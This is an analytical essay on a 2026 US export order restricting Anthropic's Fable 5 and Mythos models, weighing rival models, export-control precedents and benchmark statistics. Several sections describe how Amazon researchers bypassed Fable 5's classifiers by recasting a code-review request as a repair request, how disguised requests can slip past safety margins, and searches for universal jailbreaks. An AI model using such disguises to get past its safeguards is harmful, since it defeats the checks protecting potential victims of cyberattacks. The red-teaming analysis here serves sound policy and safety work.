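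The answer also depends on the baseline. A model that finds and exploits a flaw adds a great deal compared with a world in which no AI can read code, but Fable 5 added almost nothing to the results in Amazon's report compared with GPT-5.5. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones, but ask analysts to say which they are using. Anthropic's definition of dangerous "uplift" is marginal, because it covers only help in causing serious harm that people "couldn't have received from other sources".

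Kapoor and colleagues warn against using marginal risk alone to decide whether to release a model, because their procedure doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk. The same problem arises when a government withdraws a model, because an estimate of how much the ban hinders attackers doesn't include what everyone else loses.

### How many attacks would a ban prevent?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt. The success rate is 12% with the restricted model, 10% with the best substitute, and 4% with no such model. Without a ban, 120 attacks succeed.

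If every attacker switches to the substitute after a ban, 100 succeed instead of 120, so the ban prevents 20 attacks. If no substitute exists, 40 succeed and the ban prevents 80. If 60% of the attackers switch and the rest do without, 60 of the switchers and 16 of the others succeed, for a total of 76, so the ban prevents 44. In general, if *s* is the share of attackers who switch, the ban prevents 80 − 60*s* attacks.

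Now suppose that defenders were also using the restricted model, and that without it they miss flaws that let in 30 extra attacks.

| Attackers who switch | Attacks the ban prevents | Extra attacks because defenders lose the model | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 30 | 10 more attacks |
| 60% | 44 | 30 | 14 fewer attacks |
| None (no substitute) | 80 | 30 | 50 fewer attacks |

The ban has no net effect when 80 − 60*s* equals 30, which is when about 83% of attackers switch. If more switch, the ban causes more successful attacks than it prevents. If the harm to defenders were below 20, the ban would reduce successful attacks even if every attacker switched, and if it were above 80, the ban would increase them even if no substitute existed.

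A good substitute does not by itself make a ban pointless. The outcome depends on how many attackers switch to it, how much worse they do with it, and how much defenders lose. Nobody has published those figures for Fable 5.

The example simplifies the real case in two ways. It counts every success equally, although a model that can chain exploits into an attack on a power grid may be worth restricting even if it adds only a few successes. It also assumes that every attacker gets the restricted model's full ability, which was not true of Fable 5, because its classifiers blocked offensive work. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 attackers can get past the classifiers and the other 900 already use the substitute. If all 100 switch to the substitute after a ban, the ban prevents two attacks instead of 20. Good safeguards already prevent most of the attacks that a ban would otherwise prevent, which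 is why it mattered so much whether Amazon's bypass could go further than Amazon took it.

### What defenders lost

The best evidence that defenders stood to lose from a restriction comes from Mythos Preview. Mozilla said its Firefox team had used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Earlier work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested Mythos on its own live code and found that the model could chain minor bugs together and write code to check whether they were exploitable.

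If Mozilla's 271 and 22 reflect the models' abilities, then Opus 4.6 was a poor substitute for Mythos, for attackers as well as for defenders. The comparison is rough, since the two efforts covered different versions of Firefox and may have differed in scale, and by June both sides had models newer than Opus 4.6. Still, critics who use the Mozilla result to show that losing Mythos hurts defenders can't also say that it makes little difference to attackers.

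The open letter has the same problem. Its signatories wrote both that the models were not uniquely good and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said such statements "contradict each other", SC Media reported. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down offensive abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

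The two claims can be reconciled, though the letter doesn't do so. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working vulnerability, while a defender has to deal with all of them. A tool that finds nine flaws out of ten may therefore be almost as useful to an attacker as a perfect one, while leaving the defender with a flaw unfixed. On that view, relying on a slightly worse substitute hurts defenders more than attackers. The argument is reasonable for easy targets but fails for well-guarded software, where the only way in may be a flaw that only the best model can find.

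The order's effect also depended on who lost access. Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted defenders, so withdrawing it could hinder attackers only if they had gained access through theft or a leak. Unless officials had good reason to fear that, withdrawing it hurt defenders and had almost no benefit. But Korman noted that most defenders couldn't use Mythos in the first place, because Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing. Those defenders instead lost Fable 5, which could help them repair code.

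AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) emphasises that everyday work. The group, which organises public tests of AI models' safeguards and helped draft the open letter, wrote that independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up as attackers exploit flaws sooner after they are reported. Americans run software written by many developers who aren't American. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, similarly told Stokel-Walker that the US harms its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure loses the best defensive tools.

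Switching models can also make attackers harder to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for misuse on their own services. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own machines. A ban that pushes an attacker from a monitored model to a privately hosted one may slow the attacker slightly and deprive investigators of their only trace.

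Moussouris sees a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which several dozen countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members extended the controls to "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. According to Moussouris, the wording was so broad that it also covered disclosing vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins and coordinating defence across borders. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain it. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

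She was a party to that dispute, and she describes delays that the rule threatened to cause, not measured damage. But her account shows how officials wrote a rule about attackers' tools that also covered defenders, because the two groups exchange the same information. A request to repair code is just as ambiguous, since either group could make it.

### The foreign-availability test

US export law has its own version of the effectiveness argument. It is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part 768 of the export regulations. The bureau is the arm of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Foreign availability exists when the Commerce Secretary finds that an item meets four criteria:

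- It is of comparable quality to the controlled item. It must be alike in function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.
- It is "available-in-fact", which means that the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It comes from a non-US source, meaning a person outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.

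GPT-5.5, the one rival that Anthropic named on the night of the order, fails this test however good it is, because OpenAI is an American company. A foreign buyer who lost Fable 5 in June could have subscribed to GPT-5.5, but the US government can restrict OpenAI too. An American substitute therefore shows that a control is incomplete, whereas a foreign one may show that no American control can work.

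Kimi K2.7 is a better candidate. Its maker, Moonshot, is Chinese, and copying published model weights costs almost nothing, though running them takes hardware. Comparable quality is harder to show because it depends on what officials wanted to control. Kimi reproduced the results in Amazon's report, so it qualifies if those were the concern, but by Anthropic's own ranking it does not match Mythos's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. The Commerce Department could also ask how far Kimi depends on American technology, which the regulation lists among the evidence a claimant should supply.

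The procedure would have been too slow in any case, because the Secretary has four months to decide after opening an assessment and the June order lasted 18 days. A president can also override a finding that substitutes exist if dropping the control would harm national security. The override lasts six months and can be extended by up to 12 more. During that time the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the substitute to end its availability, and if the talks fail, it must drop the control. So even the rule that gives substitutes the most weight allows a control to continue for up to 18 months after an override.

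Part 768 covers only controls imposed for national-security purposes, and it is uncertain whether an is-informed letter to one company counts as one. It also rests on the Export Administration Act, which Congress has largely replaced. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Congress amended that act in 1988 to forbid unilateral national-security controls on anything available from abroad. The current statute has only a statement of policy that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective" and that the government should limit them to protecting specific national interests.

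### Chip-making tools and encryption

Foreign availability has occasionally led regulators to loosen an export control. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, petitioned the Commerce Department over plasma etchers, machines that carve circuit patterns into silicon. Silicon Semiconductor reported that SEMI had identified a Chinese manufacturer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to examine the claim that Chinese suppliers could provide comparable machines in sufficient quantity, and in February 2015 it announced that foreign availability existed. It then amended its rules to make the etchers eligible for an exception that lets exporters sell to civilian customers without an individual licence.

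The notice defined the etchers by measurable properties, such as the ability to produce features of 65 nanometres or less, so officials could check whether a Chinese machine matched. Comparing AI models' ability to attack software is harder because nobody has an equivalent figure for it.

Encryption is the more famous precedent, but it helps the parity argument less. In the early 1990s the US treated encryption products as munitions, although people abroad could write software using the same mathematics. When President Clinton moved many of these products to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996, he rejected the availability argument in advance. His order, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that exports could harm the country "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. It also states that officials could not discuss the facts about foreign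 products in public or in court without revealing classified information.

The Department of Commerce relied on that order when it refused to let an exporter send encryption source code abroad on a diskette. It called the exporter's foreign-availability arguments "unavailing" and reasoned that a diskette would still make encryption easier to spread. Part 768 continues to exempt those products from mandatory review.

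The Clinton administration loosened many of the encryption controls later in the decade, and Swire compares that episode with the order against Anthropic. Substitutes abroad were one of several pressures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was also challenging the controls in court, arguing that code is speech. The EFF opposed the 2026 order too, arguing that other developers were already closing the gap with Mythos. The encryption case shows that a government can accept that substitutes exist and still keep a control for years.

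### Why a leaky restriction may still be worth having

Defenders of restrictions can point to the middle row of the table, because few bans lead everyone to switch. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, note that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from such models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. A small criminal group that loses access to an easy-to-use commercial service may be unable to get the expensive chips needed to replace it.

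That barrier is lower than it looks. Companies rent out access to open-weight models, so an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that once one skilled person has stripped a model's safeguards, they can pass the altered version to many others. The barrier also doesn't apply to someone moving from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5, who needs only a new account and perhaps some new prompts. How hard it is to switch depends on which substitute attackers choose, and in June the easiest ones to adopt were American.

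A restriction that lasts only a few months may still have long-term benefits if defenders can repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access works only in the short term, because both open and closed models will soon catch up. Yet it concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind.

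The invented example can show how the ban's benefit changes over time. Suppose the 1,000 attempts recur each month, and the substitute's success rate rises steadily from 10% to 12% over six months. If every attacker switches, the ban prevents 20 attacks a month at first and none at the end, or about 60 in total. If only 60% switch, the ban still prevents 32 a month after the substitute has caught up, because the other 40% never switch. In practice, more of them would switch over time.

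The extra time helps only if defenders can use it. Project Glasswing was designed to give them a head start, and the June order interrupted it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored that head start for the approved US organisations, and a restriction on those terms is much easier to justify than the original one. The Stimson Center worries that officials will treat access controls as a replacement for repairs, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

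Finally, if substitutes weaken a control, a government can widen it to cover them. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, they temporarily removed one possible substitute. Chip-making tools again provide a precedent. Eight years after the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the licensing of etchers, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended controls to more chip-making equipment, under entries that include the one covering those etchers.

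Widening a restriction to cover rival models works best when Washington has leverage over the companies that make them. Officials could have extended it to GPT-5.5 within a day. Washington has no such leverage over Moonshot, and nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The government could try to persuade Beijing to restrain future releases, as part 768 would require after an override, but such talks take months. Until they succeed, a control on American models is useful only while those models remain clearly better than the ones anyone can download.

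## The opposing view: judge what a model can do, whatever its rivals can do

People who call the June order unfair or useless start by comparing Fable 5 with its rivals. Their opponents think a government should first judge the danger from the model itself, which depends on how much damage people could do with it and how likely the wrong people are to reach its full abilities. Neither changes just because another company sells something similar. Rivals become relevant later, when the government asks what a restriction would achieve.

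### What a harmless result can reveal

Anthropic first replied publicly to the order by saying that other models could find the same minor flaws. Michael Lowe called this potentially misleading in a forum comment on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Lowe thought the administration had handled the matter badly, but he argued that Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and that whether those safeguards work does not depend on whether another model would have given the same answer.

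Those safeguards keep the public from Mythos 5's abilities, but a request to fix Amazon's code succeeded after a request to review it had failed. Lowe found it "very implausible" that the safeguards can distinguish a minor, known flaw from a serious, unknown one. If they can't, the request to fix code might have worked just as well on a flaw that no other model could find. GPT-5.5's matching results would then be irrelevant, because they concern only the flaws that Amazon happened to use.

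Mowshowitz, who opposed the order, reported a version of the argument in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The keeper should worry that it got out, even though it attacked nobody. Mowshowitz said he would normally accept that reasoning, especially in AI safety, but he didn't think anything had got out in this case.

An attacker could find a flaw by downloading open-source code, asking a model to fix it, and comparing the two versions. The changed lines show where the flaw was. Mowshowitz considered this far-fetched, since the attacker would still have to build the exploit and GPT-5.5 would have made the same repairs. He is right about the flaws in Amazon's report, but the location of a flaw that only Mythos could find might be valuable on its own.

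In July, Anthropic's description of what it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block came close to the claim Lowe found implausible. The company wants to control the model's ability to find vulnerabilities "that other widely available models cannot". It is less concerned about flaws that other models can find, and it counts repairing simple or already identified ones as benign. If the classifiers can make that distinction, success with easy flaws is little evidence of success with hard ones. But Anthropic presented this as an aim and gave no figures on how often the classifiers achieve it. When a user asks for repairs to a long file, nobody knows which flaws it contains until the model has worked on it, so a classifier would have to recognise a hard flaw from the answer. Lowe's inference is weaker than it looked in June, but still reasonable.

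He also thought Anthropic took too much comfort from the absence of a universal jailbreak. An attacker may need only a jailbreak that works for their particular task, and can switch to another when it stops working. Anthropic partly concedes this in its draft severity scale, which lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with others materially increases the risk.

### When every model has the dangerous ability

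In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris asked, as an objection, whether the government would now control every US model, but someone who believes the ability is dangerous can answer yes.

Suppose five companies sell models that can each help the same 100 attackers break into hospitals, and each attacker needs only one model. Withdrawing one model would prevent no attacks, because its users would switch to another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that restricting it alone would achieve nothing. If a regulator accepts that argument from every company, all five models stay on sale and all 100 attacks go ahead, even though withdrawing all five models would have prevented them.

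Jassy was reportedly worried about every lab's models, which suggested a need for wider controls. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, whether the ability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it planned to send equivalent letters to other developers. Sending those letters would have answered the fairness complaint without bringing Fable 5 back. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions would become more frequent as AI systems grew more powerful, and the request to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol came soon afterwards.

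Wide use can still be evidence that an ability is less dangerous than people feared. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics of Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is some reassurance about abilities at GPT-5.5's level, but not about stronger ones. Even at that level the evidence is limited, because break-ins can go unnoticed for months and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

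The case for extending the order to every American model also depends on which ability officials want to restrict. If they want to restrict repairing code on request, the wider order would take an everyday tool away from programmers, while attackers could still download Kimi K2.7. The case is much stronger if they want to restrict building exploits, which fewer honest users need to do.

### Equal results from unequal models

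The best reason to doubt that the models were equals is that Anthropic itself ranked Mythos 5 above every rival. This ranking doesn't contradict the company's re-tests, because models that pass the same test may still perform very differently on harder tasks.

Easy tests had already misled people about Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but its lead in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In Anthropic's re-tests, models mostly had to identify known flaws, so the re-tests compared them on easy examples of the skill where Mythos's lead is less clear.

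Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon was mainly concerned that Fable 5 could be made to write "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use them to understand and fix vulnerabilities, but writing them is closer to the skill where Mythos clearly leads. However, the one demonstration in Amazon's report was simple enough for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model.

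Without the ranking, Lowe's argument would apply more strongly to GPT-5.5 than to Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is a much worse failure than the one Amazon found, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. If a failed safeguard were reason enough for an order, officials should have acted against OpenAI too. They can defend treating the two companies differently only by arguing that Fable 5 is more dangerous without its safeguards than GPT-5.5 is.

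### The administration's account

Sacks made roughly that argument. Tom's Hardware reports that he said the guardrails are what separate a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and accused Anthropic of putting the product's availability ahead of safety. The administration had also concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Neither point requires a comparison with GPT-5.5.

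Mowshowitz replied that Sacks's standard, which treats any bypass to a cyberweapon as serious, would also apply to GPT-5.5. If finding the flaws in Amazon's report counts as operating a cyberweapon, then GPT-5.5 is a cyberweapon too, and the government had not asked OpenAI to fix it. This reply fails if Sacks used "cyberweapon" to mean Mythos itself. But in that case he needed evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities, and press accounts of his post mention none.

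Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models or obtain them by diversion, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An intelligence service has the staff and time to develop a bypass much further than Amazon did, so the modest results in Amazon's report offer little reassurance. It also has little need for GPT-5.5-level help, since it can run open-weight models privately and may have better ones of its own. Restricting Fable 5 hinders such a service only if it could get Fable 5 to do things those models can't.

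The letter's wording may also be weaker evidence of what officials knew than it seems. The members of Congress understood that Lutnick was relying on an export rule about military-intelligence uses, and they asked him for the factual basis. A letter under that rule would have to mention that risk, whatever officials' reason for sending it.

### How far the bypass reached

Anthropic's main answer to the failed-safeguard argument is that the safeguards that matter didn't fail. It says the bypass reached one behaviour inside the safety margin, which consists of probably innocent requests that Fable 5 refuses as a precaution, and was still far from the dangerous behaviour that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

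How reassuring that is depends on how the bypass worked. Imagine a classifier that scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 30. A plain security review scores 40, and a request for a chain of exploits scores 95. A trick that takes 15 points off every score lets the review through at 25, but the exploit request, at 80, is still blocked. A wide margin above the limit protects well against tricks of that kind.

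Other tricks disguise the request. If a request for a repair scores 10 whatever the code contains, it gets through as easily for a critical unknown flaw as for a trivial one, however wide the margin. These scores are invented, and Anthropic has not published real ones. But Amazon's method looks more like a disguise, since the researchers reworded a request for a review as a request for a repair. That disguise would work much better for someone searching for flaws than for someone who wants a chain of exploits, which is hard to present as a repair.

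The July categories also complicate Anthropic's answer. They list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, and Anthropic wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet Amazon's researchers obtained one exploit demonstration. Anthropic can reasonably treat a demonstration for a simple flaw as part of testing a patch, but this output doesn't obviously belong in the safety margin.

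Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Sacks considered getting past the guardrails enough. Anthropic's definition helps in deciding how urgently to respond to a finding, but it is less useful for checking whether a safeguard is sound, because nothing counts as a failure until the model has given dangerous help.

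Only Anthropic has reported CAISI's praise for the safeguards, and outsiders can't check it. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

Independent tests in July gave some support. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known tricks and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as cyber. They ran the tests after Anthropic added its new classifier, and did not include attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, although the UK institute had found one. OpenAI may have fixed it by then, or the tests may have been too weak to find it.

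No company could satisfy a demand for perfect safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that the UK institute bypassed every system it tested, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours over several generations of models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that what matters is how severe a breach is and how quickly the company responds.

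That is a good answer to anyone who wants an unbreakable model, but it also supports the opposing view. If every safeguard will eventually fail, a cautious government has to consider what the model could do without safeguards, and Anthropic ranks its own model highest on that measure. The Decoder also noted that Amodei said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death".

### An experiment that could settle the question

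Mowshowitz proposed a test of whether the bypass made anything dangerous possible. It would use valuable real-world code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. He says many such cases exist. Testers who don't know where the flaw is, or what kind it is, would try to exploit the code through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. The test would then compare their results with those of people using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Amazon's test did not use hard flaws, and its testers already knew about the flaws.

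| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 finds the flaw and builds an exploit, and the rivals fail | The bypass gave access to Mythos-level attack abilities, so the rivals' matching results in June were beside the point |
| Fable 5 repairs or reveals the flaw but builds no exploit, and the rivals miss it | An attacker learns something the rivals couldn't provide, but needs skill or another tool to use it |
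| Fable 5 misses the flaw or its classifiers intervene, and the rivals also fail | Amazon's technique did not reach Mythos's abilities for this flaw, though another technique might |
| The rivals succeed too | The flaw was too easy to separate the models |

The results would be easier to interpret if testers also gave Mythos 5 the same prompts and recorded which model answered each one. If Mythos 5 also misses the flaw when someone merely asks for a repair, Fable 5's failure isn't evidence about its safeguards. Recording the model matters because Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier intervenes, which can affect the pass rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on one set of tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it.

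One clear success would be strong evidence for the opposing view, but a few failures would be only weak evidence against it. If the bypass failed on all 20 of 20 randomly chosen flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures in a row, that upper limit would be about 3%.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and outsiders would struggle to run one. They can't select the flaws without Mythos 5, and Fable 5 refuses most ordinary tests of hacking ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%. Testers would also need the June safeguards, because the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time. Anthropic or CAISI could arrange that.

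The closest published evidence comes from Endor Labs, a software-security company that tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks involving the repair of vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused none of them, and at least one of its repairs passed security tests that no other combination of model and coding agent had passed. This suggests that repair requests can bring out abilities that some rivals lack. But the flaws were already known, nobody tried to turn a repair into an attack, and a rare success among 200 tasks may be partly due to luck.

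### Why the holder still matters

The opposing view is that a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when more companies have it. But the danger does depend partly on which company controls the model, because that company decides who may use it, how closely to watch them, and how well to protect it from theft.

Lutnick let the less guarded Mythos 5 return first, to a list of named organisations, and so acted as though it mattered who held a model and who used it. Axios reported that his letter also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

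Monitoring can make a jailbreak much harder to develop. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training cyber models, reports no score for Fable 5 on one misuse test because repeated attempts to send the questions soon led to an account suspension. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to perfect a bypass would face the same obstacle. The researchers completed the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but also on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the strictness seems specific to Fable 5.

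Safeguards differ even more between firms. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models they tested, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two models with equal abilities could therefore pose very different threats. An attacker who fails to get past one company's safeguards can also try another company's model.

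None of these protections helps if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without classifiers or monitoring and nobody can switch it off. Distillation can also copy some of a model's abilities without these protections. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised that possibility when it reported that an unnamed organisation had gained access to Mythos. Mowshowitz later wrote that the concern went back to a brief incident weeks earlier and had little to do with the June order. If so, the incident is poor evidence about the jailbreak, but it could still be relevant to how well Anthropic controlled access.

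The same goes for Anthropic's choice of customers. The administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, Herrera and Nolan report, citing the Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the firm, denied any link to China. According to the Post, the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic before Amazon found anything.

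Some officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that Trump's executive order had called for, The Decoder reported. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn.

If officials doubted that Anthropic could be trusted with such a model, GPT-5.5's similar abilities would not have resolved that doubt. But they would then have needed to compare Anthropic's monitoring, security and choice of customers with OpenAI's, and the government has published no such comparison.

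## How close rival models are at finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 above every rival, while the security professionals who signed the June open letter thought other models were about as good. Several outside groups had run comparisons by then, but most compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, rather than with Mythos 5, the model under the order. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, so these tests probably make GPT-5.5 look a little closer to the restricted model than it was.

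The most often cited result came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In these tasks, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The next-best models were well behind, with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

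AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so neither result shows that a model could break into a well-defended company.

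Anthropic expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had come close within weeks.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos and that the gap on expert tasks was within the margin of error. The test therefore didn't show which model was better. The models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to separate them.

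This test was small. The four expert-level scores are all consistent with 105 runs per model, or five attempts at each of 21 tasks, and AISI also used five attempts in its earlier test of Mythos Preview. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview, with 75 successes to 72.

The uncertainty follows from those numbers. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and each model makes *n* independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

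√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.714 and Mythos Preview 0.686, with 105 runs each. The standard error of the difference is about 6.3 percentage points, so a 95% range extends about 12 points (1.96 standard errors) either way. The data are therefore consistent with GPT-5.5 being anywhere from 15 points better than Mythos Preview to nearly 10 points worse.

Showing that two models are equal requires a different procedure, called equivalence testing. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same" for the decision at hand. The models pass only if the whole range of plausible differences fits inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the range would have to lie between −5 and +5, but here it runs from about −10 to +15. The slightly narrower 90% range that statisticians often use for this test fails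 too. Even if the two models had scored the same, AISI would have needed about 650 independent runs of each to meet a 5-point margin.

The calculation overstates its precision by treating every run as independent. Five attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so five attempts at each of 21 puzzles provide less information than one attempt at each of 105 puzzles. However, both models faced the same puzzles, so a paired analysis comparing them task by task could be more precise.

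Suppose two models try the same 100 tasks once each and solve 71 and 69. If they both solve the same 65, the first alone solves six and the second alone solves four, and the 95% range is about 6 points either side of the 2-point gap. If they share only 45 successes, the first alone solves 26 and the second alone solves 24, and the range widens to about 14 points either side. The overlap also matters to the parity argument because, in the second case, an attacker who loses the first model and switches to the second can no longer do 26 of the tasks, even though the scores are nearly tied.

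Ten attempts at a network attack are even weaker evidence of how close two models are. A model that succeeds twice in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and for one that succeeds three times, the range is about 7% to 65%.

### CyberGym: more tasks, but easier ones

In a June comparison reported by Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test called CyberGym, and Mythos 5, the restricted model, scored 83.8%. Epoch AI explains that CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a real flaw from the past. The model reads a description of the flaw and must write something that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

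With that many tasks, the same formula gives OpenAI's model a 1.8-point lead, with a range from about 4.4 points ahead to 0.8 behind. The whole range falls within a 5-point margin, so by that standard the two models are equal at this kind of work. The range is still too wide to show that they are equal within 2 points.

A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for differences in how each company ran the test. One company may have allowed its model more time or better tools than the other did. The companies probably ran the test themselves. In June, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed seven CyberGym scores, all reported by the developers and none verified.

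CyberGym scores also had little room left to rise. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to work from, and it suspected that even allowing for this, the strongest models had reached the practical maximum. LLM Stats listed Mythos Preview at 83.1%, less than a point below Mythos 5. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, Anthropic reported a larger gap, with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. If CyberGym scores barely reflect an improvement that is clear on another benchmark, a near-tie on CyberGym is weak evidence that a rival model is as good at harder work.

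The tasks also leave out the hardest parts of an attack. CyberGym supplies a description of the flaw, so the model doesn't have to discover it, and a crash is usually only the first step toward a working exploit.

### Building exploits

Mythos Preview was ahead on tests that demand a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave models real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, in V8 (a widely used JavaScript engine) and in ordinary programs. The models had to use each flaw to run code of their choosing on the target, which roughly means taking over the program. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, out of a total that Epoch AI puts at 898.

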